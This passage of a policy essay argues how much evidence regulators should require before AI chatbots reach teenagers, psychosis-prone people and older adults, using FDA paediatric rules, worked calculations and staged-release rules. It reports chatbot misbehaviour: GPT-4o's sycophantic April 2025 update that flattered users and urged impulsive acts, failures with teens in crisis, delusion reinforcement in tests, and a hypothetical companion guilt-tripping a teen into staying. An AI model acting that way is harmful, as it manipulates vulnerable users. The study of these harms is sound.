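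Greater potential harm raises the standard of proof. If a chatbot gives the same dieting tips to a healthy adult and to a teenager with an eating disorder, the teenager could be harmed much more, which is why the earlier example used thresholds of 0.5 for adults and 0.8 for teenagers. Vulnerable people may also encounter the worst failures more often, because some failures occur in conversations about a crisis but not when someone is planning a holiday. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises, such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault, and referred the user to support in only 10%.

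When evidence transfers poorly between groups, the company has to provide different evidence, because a system that works in adults may not work in 14-year-olds. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied AI built for adults' scans to children's scans without adapting it. All but two reported worse performance. Programs that look for small growths in the lungs found 68–100% of them in adults but only 26–68% in children, and across all tasks the results were worst for children aged two and under. Some of the studies used the same children, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Reading a scan is also very different from talking to a teenager, but nobody has better grounds for assuming that conversational AI that works with adults will work well with teenagers.

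An adult who understands that a product is unproven can consent to the risk, which is some reason to let them buy it while the evidence is missing. A four-year-old can't consent, a 14-year-old can consent only in part, and someone in a psychotic episode may temporarily lose the ability to do so. The burden of justifying the risk then falls on someone else, and the case for selling the product without that evidence is weaker.

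### Research with children

American rules for medical research already handle all three problems. *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* (eCFR, 2001) requires an ethics board to place any study of an FDA-regulated product that involves children in one of four categories. "Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up.

| Kind of study | What the study must satisfy | Whose permission |
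|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | No further test of risk | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, but the child might benefit directly | The expected benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk and no direct benefit to the child | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the experience is similar to what the child would meet anyway, and the study is likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's condition | Usually both parents |
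| Anything else | It could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the head of the FDA approves after consulting experts and the public | Usually both parents |

Children must normally agree too, if they are capable of it. The rules call this assent. The board judges whether children are capable based on their age, maturity and psychological state, and can decide this child by child. It can let a study proceed without a child's assent if the study offers an important health benefit that the child can't get anywhere else.

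A trial of a therapy chatbot for depressed 14-year-olds would probably fall into the second category, so the researchers would have to show that the chatbot's expected balance of benefit and risk is no worse than that of available alternatives such as counselling. A sham chatbot is harder to justify because it offers no direct benefit. The FDA judges each part of a trial separately, so the board would have to find that a few weeks with the sham added only slightly to the children's risk. Close supervision by clinicians would help limit that risk.

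These rules protect children without banning research on them. The researcher always bears the burden of proof, and can impose less risk when the child stands to gain less.

### What device makers must show for children

After a study ends, a regulator has to decide whether its results apply to children. Congress addressed this for medical devices in the Pediatric Medical Device Safety and Improvement Act of 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric uses of devices*, a company that applies for premarket approval must report which groups of children have the condition the device is meant for, and how many there are, but only if that information is "readily available". The act doesn't require the company to test the device in children. The FDA can accept adult data as evidence that a device works in children if the disease and the device's effects are "sufficiently similar" in adults and children.

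A company can also ask for a humanitarian device exemption, which lowers the standard for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The company must show that the device poses no unreasonable or significant risk and that its probable benefit outweighs its risks, given the other treatments available, but it doesn't have to provide reasonable assurance that the device works. The 2007 act encouraged companies to use this route for children's devices by letting them make a profit on those devices. The exemption makes sense when a condition is too rare for a large trial. It wouldn't help the maker of a chatbot for teenage depression, which is common enough for researchers to find plenty of participants.

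### Putting a heart valve through the FDA's test

FDA's *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016) explains how the agency decides whether adults and children are similar enough. The company goes through the questions twice, once for effectiveness and once for safety:

1. Does the condition occur in children? If not, the company can't use the adult data.
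2. Did the adult studies measure an outcome that is relevant to children? Again, the company needs a yes.
3. Could any difference between adults and children change the results in a way that matters? The FDA asks about where and how long the device sits in the body, the design of the device, features unique to children such as growth, the disease, and anything else.
4. If there are no such differences and the adult data are good enough, they can replace a study in children. The FDA calls this full extrapolation. If there are differences, the company may still be able to combine adult data with some data from children, which is partial extrapolation. That requires a statistical model that can account for the differences.

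The FDA illustrates the test with replacement heart valves. Adult data are relevant to children because both can have the same valve disease, and studies of both would measure effectiveness in a similar way. But the data can't be fully extrapolated because children outgrow their valves, so each valve stays in for less time and the child needs more operations.

Partial extrapolation was still possible because the difference in effectiveness depended on valve size, not on age itself. Many adults had received valves of the relevant sizes, so a model could connect adults and children. The FDA agreed that 15 children for each valve size and position might be enough when combined with the adult data. It also wanted safety evidence about the extra operations, which it concluded the same children could provide, and it recommended a further study after approval.

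### Would a chatbot pass?

Suppose a company has good evidence that its chatbot relieves depression in adults. The adult data are relevant to teenagers, because teenagers get depressed too, researchers have versions of the usual questionnaires for them, and the chatbot doesn't act physically on the body. But a version for teenagers may have different safeguards, and young teenagers are more likely than older ones to trust a chatbot's advice. Depression can also look different in teenagers, often appearing as irritability. Teenagers also live with parents, who may read the messages or need to know about a crisis. Full extrapolation from the adult data therefore seems ruled out.

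Partial extrapolation would require something that does the job of valve size, a measurable trait that explains why teenagers respond differently and that overlaps between the two groups. Reading level, trust in the chatbot and hours of use are all plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts who benefits. Without such a trait, the company can still run a small trial in teenagers and let the adult result influence the estimate. In a simple version of the models the FDA describes, the estimate for teenagers is

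w × (teenage result) + (1 − w) × (adult result), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the teenage trial, and τ measures how much the true effects in adults and teenagers are likely to differ. Suppose the chatbot lowers depression scores by 3.5 points in adults and by 1 point in a small trial of teenagers, with a standard error of 1.5. The combined estimate for teenagers is about 2.7 points if τ is 1, and 1.5 points if τ is 3.

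The company can't estimate τ from one adult trial and one teenage trial, so it has to assume a value. If it chooses a value that treats teenagers as much like adults, it will get a more favorable estimate. Several trials in each group would help to estimate τ. Until those are available, a regulator should ask to see the company's estimate for a range of τ values.

The company may not be able to extrapolate from adult data at all. The FDA says that a device's lack of authorisation for adults may rule this out, and the agency doesn't appear to have authorised any generative AI product for mental health. The FDA's 2016 policy also doesn't cover the 510(k) route, which accounted for 97% of the AI devices on the agency's list in late 2024.

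### Therapeutic orphans

Demanding separate evidence for children can backfire. After the 1962 drug amendments, companies tested most new drugs only in adults and warned on the label that nobody had established their safety in children. Doctors prescribed the drugs to children anyway, because sick children needed treatment. In 1963 the American paediatrician Harry Shirkey called these children "therapeutic orphans". Some newborns had already died from such guesswork in the 1950s, when doctors gave them the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses that their immature livers couldn't clear.

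In 1997, Congress began offering companies six more months without generic competition for a drug if they carried out the paediatric studies the FDA asked for. Companies got the extra months whether or not the drug worked in children, so they had no financial reason to avoid unfavourable results. In 2003, Congress also authorised the FDA to require paediatric studies of many new drugs.

This produced a lot of evidence. An FDA team found that 46% of drug labels had adequate information about children in 2009, up from 22% in 1975. *Extrapolation of Adult Data and Other Data in Pediatric Drug-Development Programs* (Dunne, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 166 drugs that companies had studied in children. The FDA relied on adult evidence of effectiveness to some extent for 82.5% of them, but extrapolated fully for only 14.5%. When it extrapolated, 61% of the drugs gained approval for children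 or a new age group, compared with 34% when it didn't.

Some of the new studies revealed dangers adult trials had missed. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants, covering more than 4,400 children and teenagers, and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. When the agency analysed adult trials, it found no such increase among people aged 25 to 64, and a lower risk among those 65 and over. If antidepressants can raise the risk of suicidal thinking in one age group and lower it in another, chatbots might too.

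Device makers have never faced an equivalent requirement. According to the FDA, nearly 90% of the devices that doctors use for cardiac catheterisation in children are not approved for children.

AI devices follow the same pattern. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. The labels of 42 specifically included patients under 18, and only five of those devices were exclusively for children. The labels of 565 didn't mention age.

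*US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) counted 149 devices labelled for children out of 876. The difference from Zapotoczny and colleagues' count probably comes mostly from devices labelled for "all ages", which Zapotoczny and colleagues counted separately. A label for children doesn't mean that anyone tested the device on them. Public summaries reported test data that included children for 28 of the 149 devices, and data from adults only for 22. The summaries for the other 99 didn't make clear whether the test data included children.

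A regulator that bars teenagers from a chatbot until it has good evidence of how the chatbot affects them also needs a way to get that evidence. Otherwise, teenagers are likely to use the adult version, as children took drugs developed for adults.

### People prone to delusions

People with psychosis may be the next therapeutic orphans. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. A chatbot that agrees with its users is particularly dangerous for someone who believes that strangers are sending them coded messages, because it may help them look for the code when a friend would probably express doubt.

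In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user became steadily more delusional. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help. The models did worse when the script only hinted at the delusion. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

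Neither result shows that chatbots cause psychosis. The scripts involved no real patients, and OpenAI's figure would include people who were already ill. To find out whether chatbots make people worse, researchers would need to compare similar patients who do and don't use them, but Therabot's trial and Limbic's service both exclude such patients. It is sensible to exclude them from a first trial, but if every trial does so, clinicians will have no evidence about patients who can open a general chatbot whenever they like.

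The staged approach that could bring suicidal people into trials might also work for psychotic disorders, starting with people whose illness is stable. Most people with these disorders can make decisions most of the time, so consent is less of an obstacle than it seems. While they are well, participants could decide who should step in, and when, if they become ill during the study.

### What goes wrong when children encounter AI

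Even thorough tests of a chatbot's replies would miss many of the ways in which AI harms children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have. They assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 |
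| Misuse | 297 |
| A failure of the model itself | 196 |
| Handling of private data | 59 |

Snap's 2023 decision to put a chatbot into an app used by many teenagers was a typical deployment failure. The chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In another incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers counted this as a model failure, but the mistake would have been trivial if someone had looked at the image before the police acted.

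Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Many of the victims had never used the AI system that harmed them. At a Spanish secondary school, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, and keeping the girls off the app would not have protected them.

The exact proportions are unreliable. Two researchers coding the same incidents agreed only moderately about causes, and they may have undercounted model failures because news reports rarely include details of what happened inside a model. Jiao and colleagues also point out that the press covers sudden, shocking events much more often than gradual dependence. Still, these incidents are a good reason to make companies test the whole product in the setting where children will use it. A school buying a chatbot would then need evidence about how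 accurately it identifies suicidal pupils and what happens after it flags a pupil.

### Testing by stage of life

Most of these rules concern children, but old age can also make people vulnerable to AI. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test AI as if every user were a typical adult. They propose testing for five things that vary over a lifetime:

- how well the user understands what the system is and what its makers want
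- how easily the user can stop using it
- whether the user is still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that the system could take over
- how much damage the user could do by acting on a wrong answer
- how likely the system is to replace human company.

Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages and judge which of five areas are a particular concern in each. For teenagers, these are stopping, learning and company. For people aged 65 and over, they are all except learning. An 80-year-old may be lonely and find it harder than before to recognise a fake voice, yet still control a lifetime's savings, while a ten-year-old who believes the same voice has much less money to lose. Williams and Scurrell note that existing protections almost exclusively cover children.

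Their scheme is a proposal, and they call some of its links hypotheses. Counting concerns doesn't measure risk, since one severe concern could matter more than four mild ones. Age is a rough guide, because many 80-year-olds are sharper than many 40-year-olds. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to measure. A company selling a companion to older people could test whether they trust its wrong answers more than younger adults do, and whether they see less of their friends after six months. If neither is true, the company would have a good argument against a stricter rule based on age.

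### Teenagers' independence

Special protections can also deprive vulnerable people of benefits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress that would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. EFF argues that the bill treats a 17-year-old like a seven-year-old, and that teenagers need somewhere to explore their identities and ask questions without shame. It also fears that the bill defines companions so broadly that teenagers could lose access to homework help.

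The CHATBOT Act, another bill, would rely on parents instead. It would require companies to get a parent's consent before a teenager used a chatbot and to offer the parent an account with a full record of the teenager's conversations. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book, and that the stored conversations would attract hackers. The bill could also defeat its own purpose, because a teenager who is afraid to tell her parents something won't tell a chatbot if they can read the conversation.

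These arguments are stronger for general assistants than for companions, which, unlike library books, can flatter users and urge them to keep going. Teenagers value their independence, but that doesn't show that a particular chatbot is good for them. Still, EFF is right that a single rule for everyone under 18 is crude. Ethics boards already consider a child's maturity as well as age. A legislature can't assess each teenager, but it could at least set different rules for 13- and 17-year-olds and restrict simulated romance more tightly than factual questions about sex or depression.

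Adults have an even stronger claim to decide for themselves. A rule that barred people with bipolar disorder from chatbots would stigmatise them and require the company to identify them. For groups like this, it seems better to make the ordinary version safe enough for everyone, which means its tests have to include people from these groups.

### The limits of age checks

Any rule for teenagers depends on knowing who is a teenager. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from a photograph. On one large set of photographs, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average. That is accurate enough to tell most ten-year-olds from adults, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Checking identity documents is more accurate, but it means collecting them from adults too, as EFF (2026) told a Senate committee. EFF adds that undocumented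 people, survivors of abuse and others who avoid identifying themselves may stop using the service.

Whether an age check does more good than harm can depend on how many adults leave to avoid it. Suppose 900 adults and 100 teenagers want to use a chatbot that benefits the average adult by 0.4 units and harms the average teenager by 0.5. An age check stops 90 of the teenagers but also wrongly stops 45 of the adults. It prevents 90 × 0.5 = 45 units of harm to teenagers, while adults lose 45 × 0.4 = 18 units of benefit, for a net gain of 27. But if 68 of the other 855 adults leave because they don't want to be checked, adults lose another 27.2 units, and the check does slightly more harm than good.

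Teenagers who get past an age check receive the adult version with none of the protections meant for them. Most children have found ways around Australia's age limit for social media, according to *protect the children* on Techdirt, a technology blog that opposes such limits. A company that relies on an age check should therefore have to show how many minors get past it and what happens to them afterwards.

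When an age check is inconclusive, lawmakers have to decide who bears the consequences of a mistake. If mistakes hurt teenagers more than they inconvenience adults, New York's default of treating the user as a minor is better than Connecticut's approach, as long as an adult can correct the error without giving up much privacy. EFF points out that the GUARD Act has no appeal process for such errors.

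### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these difficulties by banning a practice instead of excluding a group. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

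Suppose a companion chatbot responds to a 14-year-old who tries to log off by saying that it will be lonely without her. A regulator could act if it showed that such messages work on teenagers because of their age, substantially change what they do, and are likely to cause significant harm. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone, or wait for an injury. But the regulator has to make its case while the chatbot stays on the market, so the burden is still close to the permissive-until-harm standard.

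The ban also leaves gaps. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count loneliness as a social situation the article covers, because anyone can be lonely, although a separate ban on manipulative AI might apply. A chatbot that fails to detect that a teenager is suicidal may also fall outside the ban, because that failure may not count as exploiting her.

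## How the number of users changes the evidence required

A regulator might expect to demand stronger evidence for a chatbot with ten million users than for one with ten thousand, because a mistake would hurt many more people. But, as noted earlier, popularity alone doesn't change the release threshold. If N people use the chatbot, the expected value of release is

N × [pB − (1 − p)H]

The number of users, N, changes the size of this total but never its sign. In the running example, where p is 0.7, the average adult can expect to gain 0.4 units from the chatbot and the average teenager to lose 0.5. The regulator should therefore release it to adults and withhold it from teenagers, whether each group has 100 members or 100 million.

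This result depends on gains and losses both growing in proportion to the number of users. It also treats the evidence as fixed, although the number of users greatly affects how much evidence is worth collecting.

### When a study is worth its cost

A study costs about the same however many people will use the product, but its value grows with the number who benefit from a better decision. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether the chatbot is beneficial. Without the study, the regulator releases the chatbot to adults, who can each expect to gain 0.4, and withholds it from teenagers, who gain nothing. With the study, the regulator releases the chatbot to both groups, but only if it is beneficial. There is a 70% chance of that, and each user would then gain 1, so the expected gain is 0.7 per person. The study is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per adult and 0.7 per teenager.

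If the study costs 100,000 units, it pays for itself above 100,000/0.3 (about 333,000) adults or 100,000/0.7 (about 143,000) teenagers.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the chatbot is beneficial or harmful. The probability that the regulator correctly releases the chatbot would then be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the probability that it mistakenly releases it would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The expected net benefit would be 0.56 − (0.06 × 4) = 0.32 per teenager. For adults it would be 0.50, only 0.10 more than without the study.

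| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a study | Release | Withhold |
| Value of a perfect study per user | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Users needed to justify it | 333,000 | 143,000 |
| Value of an 80% accurate study per user | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Users needed to justify it | 1,000,000 | 313,000 |

The study is worth more for teenagers even though a harmful chatbot would hurt them more. Withholding the chatbot already protects them from that harm, so the study is valuable to them because it could lead to a benefit they would otherwise miss.

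These totals count only people who use the chatbot after the results arrive, and there may be few of them if the company replaces the underlying model six months later. A study is harder to justify for a small company. If a chatbot has 5,000 potential teenage users, even a perfect study is worth only 3,500 units, far less than the 100,000 it would cost. At p = 0.7, the chatbot should still stay off the market. Companies with similar products could share the cost of a study. Cost is a much weaker objection for the largest companies. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, so a $10 million trial would cost less than one cent per user.

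### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a chatbot causes a psychotic episode in one in every 100,000 users. The earlier calculation for test conversations, which statisticians call the rule of three, also applies to users. If researchers see no cases among n users, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Researchers gave the chatbot to 106 people in the Therabot trial. If none of them experienced a particular harm, its true rate could still be nearly 3%. A harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users would affect about ten people if a million used the chatbot, but to rule out a rate that high, researchers would need about 300,000 users without a case.

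The rule also assumes that researchers can tell which harms the chatbot caused. Many serious harms also happen without chatbots, so researchers need a comparison group and far more people. In the earlier lawsuit example, a chatbot raised hospital admissions for self-harm from 30 to 45 per 100,000 lonely teenagers a year. A trial would need roughly 260,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If admissions rose only from 30 to 31, it would need about 48 million in each group.

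A regulator couldn't demand a trial of that size before sale, and wouldn't always need to. If one psychotic episode cancels out the benefit to 10,000 users, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would lower the expected gain for adults by 0.1 units per user, from 0.4 to 0.3, without changing the decision. The same harm could reverse a closer decision, though, and the first good evidence of the harm would probably come from people already using the product.

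### One update, hundreds of millions of users

If 10,000 counsellors each have an independent 1% chance of picking up a harmful habit, about 100 of them will do so. If one chatbot with the same 1% chance replaces them all, there will probably be no problem, but there is a 1% chance that every client will be affected. The expected harm is the same, but the chatbot is worse if a sudden surge of people in crisis would overwhelm helplines and hospitals that could cope with a steady trickle.

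OpenAI came close to this kind of failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put the number of active users at 500 million.

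OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results on the company's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

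OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the mistake reached every user, but OpenAI could also correct it faster than anyone could retrain 10,000 counsellors.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered. For a support chatbot, a company would also need to measure an outcome that flattery doesn't improve, such as the quality of users' decisions. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

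An update can also reach a whole vulnerable group at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the full version of Common Sense Media's review, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after the launch. The chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse. So even an update meant to protect teenagers needs testing before all of them receive it.

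### What OpenAI's distress estimates show

The best-known figures on how many vulnerable people use a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people were in more than one group. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the suicide figure meant about 1.2 million people and the psychosis figure slightly fewer than 600,000.

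These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. It also says that detecting enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detection system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 190 people, more than half of them by mistake.

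The measured share of conversations about mental health also depends on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. When they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, the share was 0.21%. When they counted any conversation that touched on mental health, it was 4.90%, or 23 times as many.

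Even a low failure rate could affect many people when a service has 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT does. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of 1.2 million suicidal users, that would be 12,000 people a week. The actual failure rate is unknown. In OpenAI's tests, the updated model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the company had chosen those conversations because models were likely to fail in them. Even if it is accurate, the figure of 1.2 million doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any service that large will have many suicidal users.

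*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to estimate trends across all chatbots in the United States. It counts conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
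| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. The totals are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues based their failure rates on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. They also assumed that users of every chatbot resembled ChatGPT's. The direction of the two trends is more believable, although their uncertainty analysis gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. The release threshold should depend on the share of responses that are bad, but the rising total is a good reason to spend more on finding out how the remaining failures affect people.

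OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its estimates of distress. In February, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved in OpenAI's tests. Neither included a new estimate. In November, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other serious problems who turn to AI, still relied on the 0.15% figure. If that percentage held for 1.2 billion users, it would be 1.8 million people.

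OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight. That could still be nearly 20,000 out of every million teenagers, and the figure doesn't show whether any of them are in distress. More data may come from the annual reports that California requires from companion chatbot operators. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the requirement starts in July 2027, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the reports.

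Studies of people who may have been harmed have cases but no reliable count of the users those cases came from. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. Four mentioned a death by suicide, and 32.4% reported earlier mental illness. Nobody can calculate a rate from these accounts, because people without problems had no reason to respond. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical center that linked chatbots to worsening symptoms in a small fraction of psychiatric patients. In 61% of the cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. A company that excluded people with a diagnosis would probably miss many of these patients, because they wouldn't have been diagnosed yet.

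Cause and effect are also unclear in larger datasets. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations among people with more symptoms of depression and 3.1% among people with fewer. Depressed people may simply ask for more help, so researchers again need a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots.

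### When almost everyone uses the product

People who don't use chatbots for companionship or mental health support are getting harder to find. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship. According to *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, preliminary surveys suggest that about 24% of American adults have used chatbots for mental health support, including nearly 49% of those with existing mental health problems. As these shares grow, non-users become less typical. They may already have a good therapist or be too ill to use a chatbot, and either would make them a poor comparison group for users.

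Wide use can also change life for people who never touch the product. If most of a class confides in chatbots, a girl who would rather talk to her friends may find them less interested. Suppose a chatbot makes each user 0.3 units better off directly, but every pupil, user or not, loses 0.4 times the square of the share of pupils who use it. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Share of pupils using the chatbot | Direct gain per user | Loss to every pupil | Average effect per pupil |
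|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.004 | +0.026 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Pupils who use the chatbot are always 0.3 better off than those who don't, so a study comparing the two groups would always favor the chatbot. But once more than 75% of pupils use it, the average pupil is worse off than if nobody did. Here the losses grow faster than the number of users, so the release threshold does depend on scale, and good results from a small pilot don't justify a release to everyone. Researchers could detect the problem by comparing whole schools with and without the chatbot, but only while some schools still don't have it.

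Nobody has shown that chatbots affect non-users this way. If a regulator thinks they might, it should arrange a randomised comparison of schools, like the one described earlier, before use becomes widespread.

### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company offers the product to a small group first and expands only if the results meet conditions it set in advance. Charles Manski's proposal for partial drug approval works similarly. The rule of three roughly indicates what each stage can establish.

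| Users so far | If none has had the serious harm, its rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The company also needs a rule for how many serious cases should stop the rollout. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one serious case per 10,000 users, and the current stage has 10,000 users. Chance alone could produce two or three cases even if the chatbot is acceptable. If the company must stop at three, there is an 8% chance of stopping an acceptable chatbot and an 88% chance of stopping one that causes five times as many cases as the regulator will tolerate. If it must stop at four, those chances fall to 2% and 73%. For a chatbot aimed at teenagers, it makes sense to stop at three, because wrongly continuing would harm them more than wrongly stopping.

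The company should set a limit on cases of harm before it sees any results, when it has less reason to explain cases away. An outside group should decide what counts as a case. Each stage of deployment must last long enough for the harm to appear, since sycophancy became obvious within days but dependence could take months.

Staging would also limit the damage from a bad update. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of its 500 million users in April 2025, five million people would have received the sycophantic version. But its A/B test was already a small first stage, and it failed to catch the problem because OpenAI measured the wrong thing.

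Critics can object that staged release turns the first users into test subjects. In the running example, a pilot with 1,000 teenagers would leave them 500 units worse off in expectation, while other teenagers would benefit later from what researchers learn. A company may not even have to ask an ethics board before running such a pilot.

A full release is also an experiment on users, but it involves more people and often nobody records the results. That is a good reason to release a product in stages if it would otherwise go to everyone at once, but it doesn't justify piloting a product that the regulator would otherwise withhold, because the teenagers in the pilot would be safer without it.

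Companies can get some evidence from simulations before they involve real users. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between AI models and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates for real conversations. Companies can still use simulations like these to keep a dangerous version out of a pilot, but not to find out whether a chatbot leaves a lonely 14-year-old better off after three months.

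Testing new versions on volunteers also helps. After the sycophancy failure, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in test phase before a release. Adults who volunteer for an early version know they are testing it, though they may be more confident and less lonely than the people most at risk. Starting with adults spares teenagers the first failures, but some teenagers will eventually have to be the first of their age group to use the system.

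Supervision can make the pilot fairer to the teenagers in it. Suppose clinicians read the conversations and step in quickly, which halves the damage a harmful chatbot would do to a teenager, from 4 units to 2. The release threshold for the pilot then falls from 0.8 to 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. At p = 0.7, each participant can expect to gain 0.7 − (0.3 × 2) = 0.1 units, so the pilot is worthwhile for the participants as well as for later users. The lower threshold applies only while clinicians are supervising, so the company would need strong results from the pilot before offering the chatbot without them.

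## How reversible harm changes the evidence required

Clinicians supervising a pilot can switch the chatbot off when a teenager gets worse, but that protects her only if she then recovers. The release threshold used so far doesn't account for switching the chatbot off or for recovery, because it is based on a single, final decision by the regulator. A regulator that can learn from early use and reverse its decision may be able to approve initial use on weaker evidence.

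### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which is about developing wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but one that floods it can't get the valley back. If the government expects to know more next year, keeping the choice open has value in itself, now usually called option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

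Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime and can act on it, so a ban during which nobody studies the product has none.

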